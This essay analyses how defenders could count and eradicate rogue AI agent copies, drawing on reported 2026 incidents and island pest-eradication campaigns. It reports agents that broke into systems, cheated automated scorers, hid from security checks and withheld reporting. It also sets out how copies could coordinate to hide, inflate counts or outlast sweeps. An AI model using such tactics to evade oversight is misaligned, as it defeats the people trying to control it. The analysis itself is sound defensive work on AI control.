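On the day the wiki report appeared, Willison (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that there were hints the agents had used many other wikis. Several groups started looking, and Satter and Seetharaman reported three of the results for Reuters on 9 September. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, had found 18 previously undisclosed sites, Von Arx's group had found 23, and the software developer Kenneth DeGraff had found at least 10.

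Other articles published that week gave different totals. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reported at least 12 more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) credited a volunteer group called Swarmchasers with at least 14 and said that Von Arx and her colleagues had added 10 to their report. Two totals for Von Arx's group, 10 and 23, were therefore published within two days. The 23 were finds that the group considered credible, which may be a looser standard than the one for adding a site to the report.

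Yoon's 18 sites and the Von Arx group's 23 are two lists of the kind that mark–recapture needs. Satter and Seetharaman say that most investigators identified a common core of sites, but they don't say how many appeared on both lists. The answer would make an enormous difference to the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

| Sites on both lists | Different sites found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 23 | 23 |
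| 9 | 32 | 46 |
| 3 | 38 | 138 |

Complete overlap would suggest that the searchers had found every site, while an overlap of 3 would mean they had found barely a quarter of them.

Even if someone published the overlap, the estimate would probably be too low, because the searches were not independent. Many investigators searched other sites for text from the German wiki, or for similar usernames and the same obscure questions. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a member of Swarmchasers, gave the report's data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases. Investigators who start from the same data will tend to find the same sites and miss the same ones, such as a site where the agents used different wording or one that search engines don't index. The investigators published some of their finds, so later searchers could also have added sites from earlier lists.

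False finds would have the opposite effect. Axios notes that much of what Swarmchasers found has no independent confirmation. If 9 sites were on both lists but each list also contained 4 mistakes that the other didn't, the formula would give 46. Without the mistakes, it would give 14 × 19 / 9, or about 30. The estimate also depends on how a site is defined. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts six of the affected wikis, which could reasonably count as six sites or one.

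A reliable count of sites still wouldn't show how many agents there were. Agents made close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, according to Nolan. Researchers found on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that agents had requested a single web address tens of thousands of times. Those requests could have come from thousands of agents making 10 each or a handful making 10,000 each.

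The wiki report's earliest sign of the agents dated from 11 May, but *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes activity between March and September. The investigators spent 48 hours searching public data and found that agents had probed more websites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. Some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so a longer search of the same data might still have missed some activity. "We have no idea how much is out there," Von Arx told Reuters, and none of these later findings included a new total for the number of agents.

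OpenAI could presumably produce a better count from its internal records. As of 10 September it had acknowledged only the German wiki, according to Axios. It told ITPro (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*) that it was still reviewing its agents' activity and prioritising cases by type and severity. This is a sensible way to deal with harm, but it makes early estimates of the total unreliable because the mildest cases will be counted last.

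### The incident that Anthropic's first scan missed

Internal records don't guarantee a complete count either. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought its Claude models might have had internet access. On 30 July, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The scan had missed a fourth incident, from January.

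Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search its records, and the search missed one set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company found them in August while compiling material for METR, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic knew exactly how many transcripts it had scanned but had underestimated how many it needed to scan. Reading the original 141,000 more carefully would not have helped if the fourth incident was not among them.

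The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before, and found no incidents beyond those four, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This is much better evidence that the count is complete, because the company is now far less likely to have forgotten a batch of transcripts. But it doesn't show how often the search detects an incident in a transcript that contains one.

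Anthropic could test that by checking whether the search finds the four known incidents without help. But with only four incidents, even if the search found them all, Anthropic could be 95% confident only that it detects more than about 47% of such incidents. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, so a search that recognises them might do worse on incidents that arose in some other way.

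## Could copies of an AI agree to hide their numbers, and what would it cost them?

The AI agents of 2026 cooperated on a large scale, but nobody has shown that they tried to hide how many they were. To do that, copies would have to make matching decisions about when to be visible. They could coordinate by exchanging messages, or decide separately and reach the same answer because they are the same model.

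Copies that exchange messages can make more elaborate plans, such as dividing themselves into a hidden group and a visible one. But the messages also give searchers something to find, as the shared marker on the Hugging Face attackers' message board did. Copies that decide separately avoid this risk.

### Coordination without communication

People can often coordinate without talking. Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Random guesses would match 1% of the time, but people do better because many choose a number that stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

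Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether AI models have focal points too. They gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the version, players picked an answer, guessed what someone else would pick, or tried to match another player. The researchers put each question to the models 90 times, with the answers in different orders, and calculated the chance that two randomly drawn responses would be the same.

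The models agreed more often than people did when they only had to pick an answer. When they had to guess or coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Much of their agreement therefore seems to come from shared habits rather than from working out what another player would do. More reasoning didn't help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first answer on the list, which fails if another copy sees the list in a different order. Models from the same family agreed considerably more than mixed groups because their answers varied less, so identical copies would probably agree even more.

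In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) studied two instances of one model that had no shared memory and no earlier agreement. One instance, the sender, saw two words, learned which was the target, and wrote a description of each. The other, the receiver, read the descriptions and chose a word. Each of the 300 word pairs was played twice, once with each word as the target, and counted as a success only if the receiver was right both times, so guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. The seven models succeeded on 69% to 100%. The task was easy because the sender could write "this is the target", and many did. Most models did much worse when they had to hide the signal from an outside reader, though one was hardly affected. Instances of one model also coordinated better than models from different families.

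These results make it plausible that copies of one model could agree on a simple choice without talking, but they don't show that copies could distort a population count in a chosen way. In the hiding case, 900 copies hid while 100 stayed visible, but copies that reason identically would tend to make the same choice rather than split nine to one. They could more easily all hide at once, given a common signal such as public news of a search. A sweep would then find very few copies, and defenders might conclude that very few existed.

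### Which wrong number would help the copies?

Copies that want to survive have an obvious reason to make their number look low. Defenders who think 100 copies remain when there are 1,000 will probably spend less on searching and stop sooner.

An inflated count could help the copies by making eradication look hopeless, or by sending defenders after copies that don't exist. If defenders believe there are 8,200 copies instead of 1,000, they could waste months looking for the other 7,200. But they might also take measures they would never consider against a small population, such as shutting down whole networks. Germany had this problem in the 1930s, when its exaggerated strength added to the pressure on Britain to rearm. Pretending to be thousands of working copies would also take a lot of hardware.

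The copies might settle for making the count uncertain. Suppose defenders know only that there are between 100 and 8,200 copies. If the defenders need firm evidence before taking disruptive action, they will respond as if there were 100, which benefits the copies. If they plan for the worst case, they will respond as if there were 8,200, and the copies would have been better off with an accurate count.

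A low count therefore seems the safest aim for a small population that wants to be left alone, while a high count makes more sense for one that wants to threaten or bargain. This is an argument from incentives, and neither of the coordination experiments tested which count AI systems would choose.

### The cost in growth

A copy that stays quiet can't do much to start new copies, because searchers look for activity like breaking into computers and moving large files. In the simplest case, hidden copies start no new ones.

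A population that grows by 10% a day doubles in about 7 days. If 90% of the copies hide and the rest carry on as before, the population grows by 1% a day and doubles in about 70 days. Starting from 1,000 copies, it would reach about 17,400 after 30 days if none hid and about 1,350 if 90% did.

Hiding makes up for the lost growth only if it prevents enough losses. Suppose the 10% growth comes from adding 12% a day while defenders remove 2%. Hiding 90% of the copies would prevent at most 1.8 percentage points of losses but give up 10.8 points of additions.

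Hiding slows growth but can help a population of copies outlast a search. If defenders remove 20% of open copies a day but only 0.5% of hidden ones, a fully open population of 1,000 would lose 200 copies a day and add 120, shrinking by 8%. With 90% hidden, it would lose about 25 and add 12, shrinking by a little over 1%. With every copy hidden, it would shrink by 0.5%.

The cost may be higher if copies need one another's help. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, N copies work together on each attempt to add more, and their chance of success rises with N:

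p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−β).

Here p_ref is the success rate measured with N_ref copies, and β describes how much extra copies help. The population grows only if p(N) exceeds a critical value, which is the share of copies lost during an attempt divided by the number of new copies each existing copy adds after a success.

In one of their examples, 16 copies succeed 10% of the time, β is 0.035 and the critical value is 20%. The population then needs about 463 collaborating copies to grow. A thousand collaborating copies would succeed 22% of the time and multiply. If 900 of them went quiet and stopped helping, the other 100 would succeed only 16% of the time and would lose members faster than they added them. Crawley and Tanaka chose these values to illustrate the effect and don't claim they describe real AI systems. But if collaboration matters as much as it does in their example,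 hiding could turn growth into decline instead of just slowing it.

### Slip-ups in a large population

Hidden copies will sometimes make mistakes. If each copy has a 0.001 chance a day of doing something that reveals it, 100 copies will produce a sighting about every 10 days, and 10,000 copies will produce about 10 sightings a day. To have an even chance of going a year without a sighting, 10,000 copies would each need a daily risk of about 1 in 5 million.

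These figures are for copies that slip up independently, but copies that behave alike may share a flaw. If a single flaw had a 0.001 chance a day of exposing all 10,000 copies at once, the average would still be 10 sightings a day, but defenders would probably see nothing for the first year and might later find them all.

A large population of copies would struggle to hide its existence, but it might still hide its size. Ten sightings a day could come from 10,000 copies, or from 100,000 copies that are each a tenth as likely to be seen.

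### When one copy gains by breaking the agreement

An agreement to hide creates a conflict of interest if some copies keep it better than others. Suppose 990 of 1,000 copies keep the agreement and grow by 1% a day as a group, while the other 10 reproduce openly and grow by 10% a day. If new copies behave like the ones that started them, the open group will outnumber the rest after about 54 days. The open copies gain more descendants, but the search they provoke puts every copy at risk. If defenders quickly caught only the open copies, reproducing openly would bring no advantage.

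This can happen only if the differences pass from one copy to the next. Copies with identical weights vary less, so selection has less effect on them, but they can still differ in their instructions and memories. A population that recruits other AI systems will be more varied. Similarly, cells in an animal's body share nearly all their genes and mostly restrain their own division, but a mutation that lets one cell divide freely can produce a tumour that kills the animal.

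Restraint can also last if whole groups survive or fail together. This could happen if the copies were split into many separate groups and defenders eliminated an entire group whenever they noticed one member reproducing openly. If 1% of copies are inclined to reproduce openly, about 90% of groups of 10 will have no such member, compared with 37% of groups of 100. If defenders eliminate a group within days, open reproduction has little time to spread, but after two months the open copies may already be the majority and have started new groups. A fast search would therefore leave mainly the groups that were best at staying quiet.

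The copies have little conflict if they share a goal and don't mind which of them survive to pursue it. Aharon and colleagues tested GPT-oss-120B in a game where players' interests partly conflicted. Two players separately decided who should get each of several disks on a board. If they agreed, the chosen player received the disk's value, and if they disagreed, both lost 20% of that value. The model did about as well as a strategy that always gave a disk to the nearest player. But its opponents' moves came from records of students' games, so the experiment doesn't show how two copies would treat each other.

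### Agents that risked their own tasks

The best evidence about sacrifice comes from the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Wijk and colleagues, some of them volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tests. For example, agents tried to crash the program they were supposed to hack, to see whether an easier version would load instead. If that didn't work, they couldn't restore the original. A coordinating agent appointed recruiters to find volunteers whose computing budgets had nearly run out. Another agent reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," and agreed to end its run even though it had a very large budget left.

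Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents free-riding on the others' work. They also searched the transcripts for agents that considered reporting the hacking or cheating to a human, and found between three and six, none of which tried to do it. Reporting matters for concealment because a single informer could expose a whole group.

But cooperation had limits. One agent had invented a way to send the others information about the automated scorer after its own run ended, but removed it from its own test because it thought the risk of failing was too high. Another gave the group about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. One similarly impatient copy could undermine an agreement to hide by triggering a search for all of them. A third agent considered keeping a hacking method to itself until it had used it, because a rush of other agents using it might lead someone to fix the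 flaw.

The sacrifices are good evidence that AI agents will sometimes accept a loss to help a group, but they don't come close to showing that agents would jointly hide their numbers. Many volunteers had seen the answer to their test in a way they expected to disqualify them, so they thought they had already failed. They also hoped to find a general method of cheating that would help many agents, and they could discuss their plans on the message board. One researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of their behaviour. The agents also weren't starting new agents that inherited their habits, so selfish ones couldn't multiply.

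Their concealment also had a different purpose, which was to fool the scorer and get past automated security checks. They rarely reasoned about evading people, and Wijk and colleagues describe no attempt to make the group look smaller or larger than it was.

### Could a quiet population last?

METR argued in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) that rogue AI agents could run on many small, hidden groups of computers. It thought agents skilled at existing anonymity techniques could probably survive most attempts to shut them down.

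The opposing argument is that copies have to act to gain money, computers or influence, and the more they do, the easier they are to find. Crawley and Tanaka's basic model leaves this out, because in it a copy's risk of being lost doesn't depend on the size of the population. They suggest an extension in which larger populations lose a greater share of their copies to detection. Growth could then stop at the size where losses equal additions.

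Spreading out protects copies but makes them less capable. Suppose each of the 10,000 copies has a 0.001 chance of slipping up each day, and each sighting exposes every copy in the same group. About 10% of the population would be exposed each day in groups of 100, 1% in groups of 10, and 0.1% if each copy worked alone. But a group of 10 working alone would be far below the 463 copies needed for growth in Crawley and Tanaka's example. Isolated groups would also find it harder to agree on a response when defenders changed their methods.

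METR's argument is convincing for a small or inactive population. If 0.1% of the isolated copies were lost each day, half would still be running after nearly two years even if they never reproduced, and the population could last indefinitely by replacing the lost copies. The argument that concealment is self-limiting is stronger for a population that tries to stay hidden while growing fast or doing a lot of work.

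Both conclusions depend on the slip-up rate, and 0.001 is only an assumption. If the daily risk were 0.05, half of the isolated copies would be gone in two weeks unless they replaced their losses. Neither the July investigation nor the coordination experiments measured how often an AI system reveals itself while trying to stay hidden.

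## How far does a wrong count throw off an eradication plan?

Defenders would want to count rogue copies mainly to plan how to remove them all. A wrong count disrupts such a plan less than one might expect, as long as the copies are as easy to find as the planners think.

### A wrong total on its own

Suppose each sweep finds and removes half of the remaining copies, and defenders want to continue until the expected number of survivors is no more than 0.01. If they start with 1,000 copies, they need 17 sweeps. If they start with 10,000, they need 20. When each sweep removes a share v of the copies,

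sweeps needed = ln(N / 0.01) / ln(1 / (1 − v)), rounded up.

The number of sweeps grows with the logarithm of N, so a population ten times larger needs only three or four more. A population of 1,000 copies produced an estimate of 100 in the hiding case, for which planners would schedule 14 sweeps, and 8,200 in the shy case, for which they would schedule 20. If every copy really had a visibility of 0.5, stopping after 14 sweeps would leave an expected 0.06 copies, a larger risk than planners intended but still a small one.

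This calculation assumes that a sweep can deal with any number of copies. If a team can remove at most 100 per sweep, 1,000 copies take 23 sweeps and 10,000 take 113. The total matters even more if the copies multiply between sweeps. At 10% growth each time, the same team would slowly reduce a population of 1,000 copies, but a population of 1,200 would keep growing.

The supplies needed can also depend on the total. *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population* describes a campaign on Ilha do Meio, a small Brazilian island with no earlier rat count. In the first week, the team estimated 540 rats per hectare, compared with an earlier estimate of 37 for the neighbouring main island, and had to recalculate on the spot how much poison they needed.

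Collaboration between copies is another exception. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, the size of a population doesn't affect whether it grows if copies work alone, because additions and losses both rise in proportion to N. Size can determine whether the population grows if copies collaborate. In their example, the threshold is 463 copies. Defenders might stop when they believed 300 copies were left, expecting the rest to dwindle. If the true number were 600, the population would grow back.

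### Copies that are harder to remove

Hidden copies do more harm to an eradication plan than a miscount alone would, because they are also harder to remove. Suppose each sweep removes half of 900 ordinary copies but only 1% of 100 hidden ones. After 17 sweeps, the ordinary copies are almost certainly gone, but about 84 hidden copies remain. Reducing the hidden copies to an expected 0.01 would take 917 sweeps, and even a single hidden copy would take 459 to reach that level. The plan could therefore fail even if the planners knew from the start that there were exactly 1,000 copies.

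In this example, the searchers would have some sign that copies remained, because each of the last few sweeps would still find about one. If the hidden copies had a visibility of zero, the sweeps would stop finding any.

Regrowth makes the problem worse. If the surviving copies grow by a fraction g between sweeps, the population declines only if

(1 − v) × (1 + g) < 1, or equivalently v > g / (1 + g).

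If the number of copies grows 10% between sweeps, each sweep must remove more than about 9% of them for the population to shrink. If the number doubles, each sweep must remove more than half. More frequent sweeps help because they leave less time for growth.

This condition has to hold for each group of copies separately. In the example, the first sweep removes 45% of the whole population, far more than the 9% needed. But if the hidden copies also grow by 10% between sweeps, there will be about 390 of them after the 17th sweep. Growth of just over 1% would keep their numbers from falling. If they start no new copies while hiding, their numbers will fall, but very slowly.

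Ramsey and Will (2012), in *Framework for undertaking eradication programs on insular populations of vertebrate pests*, give three conditions for success: every animal must be at risk from the removal methods, none may arrive from outside, and removals must outpace births. Concealment threatens the first condition, and also the third if hidden copies reproduce. A rogue population could also break the second by recruiting AI systems that were already running.

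### Estimating what is left from what has gone

Planners can revise their count as they go by using a depletion estimate. If the first sweep removes n₁ copies and the second removes n₂, then

N̂ = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂).

As before, removals of 200 and then 160 give 1,000. The implied visibility is (n₁ − n₂) / n₁, which here is 0.2.

Now suppose the first sweep alarms the 800 survivors and they halve their visibility from 0.2 to 0.1. The second sweep removes 80, and the estimate is 40,000 / 120 = 333. The planners have removed 280, so they believe 53 remain, when 720 do. They also believe visibility is 0.6, six times the true figure.

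The mistake about visibility does most of the harm. If the planners fix the number of further sweeps in advance, again aiming for 0.01 expected survivors, and visibility stays at 0.1, these are the results:

| What the planners get right | Further sweeps planned | Expected copies left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (they assume 53 copies at 0.6) | 10 | 251 |
| Only the number of copies, 720 | 13 | 183 |
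| Only the visibility, 0.1 | 82 | 0.13 |
| Both | 107 | 0.01 |

Planners who kept checking their estimate would soon notice a problem, because the third sweep would remove 72 copies instead of the expected 32. Coordinated copies could keep them from noticing by becoming even less visible, so that removals fell at the expected rate. The copies would then lose about 53 more and keep 667.

Two sweeps are too few for a reliable estimate, even with a passive target. If the first sweep removes 200 of 1,000 copies, the second sweep's total would usually fall between 138 and 182 by chance alone, which gives estimates from about 650 to 2,200. Regrowth adds further error. If the 800 survivors grow by 10% before the second sweep, it removes 176 and the formula gives 1,667. If they grow by 25%, both sweeps remove 200 and the formula fails because it divides by zero, though equal totals do at least indicate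 that removals are only keeping pace with growth.

Ramsey and Will suggest plotting total removals against total effort. If the curve doesn't flatten, the campaign isn't outpacing replacement. But the curve will also flatten if the remaining animals have become impossible to catch by that method. They say managers can recognise this only by running a separate monitoring programme alongside the removals.

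Depletion estimates can be very good when there are many weeks of data and the targets don't coordinate a response. Ramsey, Parkes and colleagues (2010), in *Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California*, fitted a model to weekly records from a campaign that used more than 30,000 trap-nights (one trap set for one night). After hunters had removed 57 cats, the model gave a 95% chance that between 1 and 4 remained, and the hunters found two more. The model let the chance of catching a cat vary with the number of traps, but assumed that the same number of traps always gave the same chance. That assumption would fail for AI copies that became harder to find as the search went on.

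### Pig hunts on four islands

*The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* reports that 88% of 1,227 completed attempts to clear islands of invasive animals succeeded, not counting islands that the animals later reinvaded. But more than half of all recorded campaigns targeted rats, and nearly all successful rat campaigns used poison, which managers can spread over a whole island without finding each rat. Pigs are a better comparison with AI copies because hunters have to find most of them, and the survivors can learn.

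Cox, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *A local eradication pilot study of methods for feral pig eradication*, list four successful campaigns on large islands:

| Island | Hectares | Pigs removed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Rosa, California | 21,527 | 1,175 | 33 |
| Santa Cruz, California | 25,064 | 5,036 | 14 |
| Santa Catalina, California | 19,400 | about 12,000 | 154 |
| Santiago, Galápagos | 58,465 | about 18,000 | 360 |

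Santa Cruz is slightly larger than Santa Rosa, and hunters there removed over four times as many pigs in less than half the time. The two longest campaigns had the highest totals partly because pigs kept breeding, so these totals aren't the numbers alive at the start.

Before the Santa Cruz campaign, biologists said the island could hold as many as 4,000 pigs when food was plentiful (Los Angeles Times, 2002). Hunters removed about a quarter more than that. The difference doesn't measure a counting error, because the figures come from different years and the later one includes births, but the extra pigs didn't stop the eradication. The campaign cost $5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Island pig eradication completed*.

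The managers worried more about what it meant when they stopped finding pigs. *Facing the dilemma at eradication's end* (2007) examines whether the pigs were gone or had become better at escaping detection. To help answer this, *Quantifying eradication success* uses the hunting records to work out how the chance of detecting a pig depended on search effort.

On Santiago, wary surviving pigs helped prolong the campaign. Cruz, Donlan and colleagues (2005) report in *Conservation action in the Galápagos* that hunters removed 1,896 pigs in 1989 and 523 the next year with similar effort. The two-sweep formula, which ignores births, would have given a starting population of about 2,600 and about 200 survivors. The managers then cut back the hunting, and eradication took another ten years.

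Some of the remaining pigs learned to avoid one of the poisons. They would inspect a poisoned goat carcass and leave it, or eat only the head, which contained no poison. The share of poisoned baits that pigs took fell from 57% in 1985 to 15% in 1995–96, but this doesn't show how wary they had become, because there were also fewer pigs. The hunters believed they had shot the last pig in April 2000, but monitoring teams found another that October, on their seventh trip. For more than a decade, the hunters had also put in less than a third of the yearly effort they later needed, so wariness doesn't explain most of the 30 years.

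Santa Catalina had similar trouble with the last few pigs. Garcelon, Ryan and Schuyler, in *Application of Techniques for Feral Pig Eradication on Santa Catalina Island, California*, describe removing 817 pigs from one fenced zone in two years, 72% of them with traps. The managers thought so few were left that they moved most of the work elsewhere. Over the next two and a half years, they removed another 36 from that zone, only 14% of them with traps. This suggests the survivors avoided traps, though the staff who returned to the zone usually hunted on foot or with dogs and may have set fewer traps. Cox and colleagues list the campaign as completed in 2003, but a few pigs were still on the island that November.

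### Would the hunters' corrections work on AI copies?

The managers on Santa Cruz tried to keep the pigs from becoming wary. Cox and colleagues say the aim was to leave no surviving pigs that had seen others caught or killed. The managers fenced the island into smaller units, quickly removed about 95% of the pigs in each with traps and helicopters, and sent in hunters with dogs for the rest. If a helicopter crew found a group of pigs and expected some to escape, they left the group alone and trapped it later.

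AI copies might learn of a removal without witnessing it. A pig on the other side of the island doesn't know that hunters have removed a group, but copies in regular contact would notice when others stopped answering. Defenders could try to simultaneously remove all the copies that communicate with one another. They could also cut the links between parts of a network. Like a fence, this would stop copies from moving, but it would also stop warnings. Defenders would have to cut the links before the first removals, when they knew least about where the copies were.

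Another correction was to change methods. On Santiago, the managers switched to a different poison, and they think every pig that ate the new bait died. In Pinnacles National Monument in California, trapping removed most of the pigs, but removing them all took a combination of techniques (McCann and Garcelon 2008). A second method can also show how many pigs the first one missed. In Cox and colleagues' trial on a peninsula of Auckland Island, a helicopter team with a thermal camera killed 10 pigs, and ground hunters with dogs then killed 5. The helicopter team had found about two-thirds of the pigs, assuming the ground hunters missed none and ignoring a little movement through the fence.

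A new method works best if the animals that avoid the old one don't also avoid the new one. *Optimising Control Device Luring Strategies for Invasive Predator Control* makes this point about adding a second lure to traps, but notes that there are almost no data on whether predators respond to different lures independently. Coordinated AI copies could all respond to a new method after its first success, so defenders would do better to introduce it in many places at once. Methods that require less cooperation from the target should last longer. Garcelon and colleagues valued dogs because they can find a pig by scent even if it never goes near a trap. AI copies need computing power to run, so looking for unexplained use of it would be a rough equivalent.

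Hunters also tagged and released "Judas pigs" to lead them to other pigs. Defenders could similarly leave a known copy running and watch whom it contacts. Unlike pigs, though, copies could suspect surveillance and stop contacting any copy that might have been found, or let it contact only a group they were willing to lose. Defenders might still find some copies this way, but they couldn't treat them as a fair sample of the population.

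On Santa Catalina, managers sometimes left a zone alone for a while, which let the surviving pigs return to their normal habits. AI copies could wait out a pause or use it to multiply. A population growing 10% a day would be 2.6 times as large after a ten-day pause. A pause would therefore help only if the copies became much easier to find once they resumed their activity.

The separate monitoring on Santiago seems the most likely of these corrections to work on coordinated copies. The teams placed unpoisoned goat carcasses at regular intervals across the whole island, including places where nobody had recently seen a pig, and found the last pig by checking the carcasses for signs of feeding. The equivalent for AI copies would be to inspect randomly chosen machines, regardless of what earlier sweeps had found there. This would still fail if copies could recognise an inspection and hide from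 it, or were running on machines that the defenders couldn't inspect.

### When the count is too high

If defenders know the visibility, even a large overestimate adds only a few sweeps, as it did when planners prepared for 8,200 copies instead of 1,000. Defenders may waste much more if they hire staff or buy equipment in proportion to the count.

Overestimates from depletion data throw a plan off more because they come with an underestimate of visibility. In the earlier example, the first sweep removes 200 of 1,000 copies and the survivors raise their visibility from 0.20 to 0.24. The formula then estimates 5,000 copies with a visibility of only 0.04. Planners would expect to need 322 sweeps in total, when 52 would be enough at the original visibility.

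This error could make a feasible campaign look hopeless. If the population also grows by 10% between sweeps, the second sweep removes 211 copies. Planners who correctly allow for that growth will again estimate 5,000 copies at a visibility of 0.04. They will conclude that each sweep removes 4% of the copies, less than the 9% needed to offset growth, and that the population is growing by about 6% from one sweep to the next. The population is actually shrinking, because each sweep removes more than 20% of it.

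The copies couldn't keep up this deception for long if the defenders continued. To match the planners' expectations, the next three sweeps would have to remove 223, 235 and 249 copies. About 113 would then be left, too few even after regrowth to supply the 263 the planners expected next. Copies that exaggerate their numbers by letting searchers remove more of them therefore need the defenders to give up early. They would lose less by using decoys that are not working copies, but searchers who examined what they had removed could discover this.

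None of these island campaigns ended because of an inflated count. But they are a poor guide to how often inflated counts stop an eradication, because managers who think an island has too many pigs to clear may never start a campaign, and would then have no removals to compare with their estimate.

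## How far does a wrong count throw off an estimate of extinction?

Defenders who undercount the copies tenfold can usually correct their removal plan with three or four more sweeps, but the same undercount can reverse a forecast of extinction.

Suppose a campaign has a fixed length, and each copy has a probability s of leaving a surviving line, meaning that the copy or one of its descendants is still running at the end. If the lines survive or die independently, the population goes extinct only if every line does:

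probability of extinction = (1 − s)^N.

With s = 0.001, the probability of extinction is 90% for 100 copies, 37% for 1,000 and 0.005% for 10,000. In the hiding case, where 1,000 copies produced an estimate of 100, defenders would put the probability at 90% when it was actually 37%. In the shy case, where the estimate was 8,200, they would put it at 0.03% and might abandon a campaign that had a 37% chance of success.

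Planners can make up for a miscount by adding sweeps, which lower s, but a forecaster takes the campaign as given, so nothing offsets an error in the exponent N.

The miscount matters most when N × s is near 1. If s were 0.00001, extinction would be at least 99% likely with either 100 or 1,000 copies. If s were 0.1, it would be practically impossible with either number. But hidden copies usually have a higher s than visible ones. If the 100 visible copies have an s of 0.001 and the 900 hidden ones have an s of 0.01, the true probability of extinction is about 0.01%, but defenders who know only about the visible copies would estimate it at 90%.

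### Rescue by a better-adapted variant

Biologists have a theory of where the surviving line might come from. In evolutionary rescue, a population that is shrinking towards extinction survives because a variant suited to the new conditions arises, or was already there, and multiplies in time. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, worked out the probability for a population that shrinks by a fraction r each generation:

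probability of rescue = 1 − e^(−b × N × (f + u/r)).

Here f is the share of individuals that already carry a suitable variant, u is the chance per generation that an individual gives rise to a new one, and b is the chance that one such variant founds a lasting line. Most new variants disappear by chance while still rare, so b is usually small.

If a population of 1,000 copies shrinks by 10% a day, and one generation lasts a day, the copies will run for a total of about 10,000 copy-days before they die out. If a suitable variant arises once in every 1,000 copy-days, about 10 will arise in that time. If one in ten of those founds a lasting line, the expected number of lasting lines is 1. The probability of extinction is then e^(−1), or 0.37, as it was for 1,000 copies in the first example. Each original copy again contributes a 0.001 chance of rescue.

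*Surviving environmental change* (Tanaka and Wahl, 2022) gives three reasons why the chance of rescue rises with population size, N. A larger population is likely to contain more suitable variants at the start, produces more new ones, and takes longer to reach zero. When conditions worsen gradually instead of suddenly, the outcome depends on the product of population size and mutation probability, according to *Adapt or perish* (2020). A tenfold error in either would therefore throw off the estimate equally.

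Existing variants contribute more than new ones when f is greater than u/r, which is 1% in the example. If 90% of copies already run where the campaign can't reach them, f is far above that threshold.

A rescued population also looks for a while as if it is dying out. Under Orr and Unckless's approximation, if only one of the 1,000 copies were resistant, and its line survived and grew by 5% a day, the total would on average fall for about 35 days, to just under 90, before recovering. Defenders who checked on day 35 would see a 91% reduction.

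Tanaka and Wahl also found an exception, in which extinction is most likely at an intermediate population size when the life-saving variant was slightly harmful before conditions changed. Natural selection keeps such a variant rare in a large population, but in a very small one it can become common by chance. This probably matters little for AI copies, because the pattern takes around 100,000 generations to develop at the mutation rate that Tanaka and Wahl mostly used.

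### When copies design their own variants

If AI copies reproduced only by duplicating their weights, u would be zero. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that a language model can't evolve by copying its own file, because the copy is perfect. Random errors wouldn't help much either. Hintze built tiny language models that reproduce by writing a short program that trains the next model. Of 60 offspring over three generations, 17 contained errors, and all of those errors were fatal.

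Copies with identical weights can still deliberately change their instructions, tools and memories. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways for a population to adapt. Under natural selection alone, the population adapts only as individuals that already behave correctly multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. If individuals can learn and pass on what they learn, the population no longer depends on those rare individuals. It adapts faster still if each individual generates several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best, provided learning is effective enough.

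Survival depends less on N if copies can work out how to survive a campaign. If each copy had an even chance of doing so, 10 copies working independently would have a 99.9% chance that at least one succeeded, so defenders who mistook 1,000 copies for 100 would lose little accuracy in estimating extinction. Communication could also let more copies survive, because a copy that finds a solution can tell all the others, whereas a successful mutation saves only the line that carries it.

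More copies would still help with difficult problems, but with diminishing returns. In Lo and Zhao's model, the extra speed from testing n variants grows at best like 2 × log n, so going from 100 variants to 1,000 increases that extra speed by only about half. For harder problems, the gain approaches a ceiling. Copies of one model may also all try the same idea, in which case a thousand attempts could achieve little more than one.

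Designed changes can also be bad. Lo and Zhao show that if the agents judge their variants against the wrong target, more searching takes them to the wrong behaviour faster. Copies that tested themselves against a detector the defenders didn't use could keep improving their scores without surviving any longer. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AIs that design their own successors and also finds that improvement isn't guaranteed. Reproductive success doesn't have to rise over the generations, and can even fall to zero, without further assumptions, such as every AI having some minimum chance of making a line of successors just like itself. Harris's model leaves out communication between AIs and lets humans decide which ones get computing power, so it fits a rogue population poorly. It still gives reason to doubt that AI systems that redesign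 themselves are bound to get better at surviving.

### A population size needed for growth

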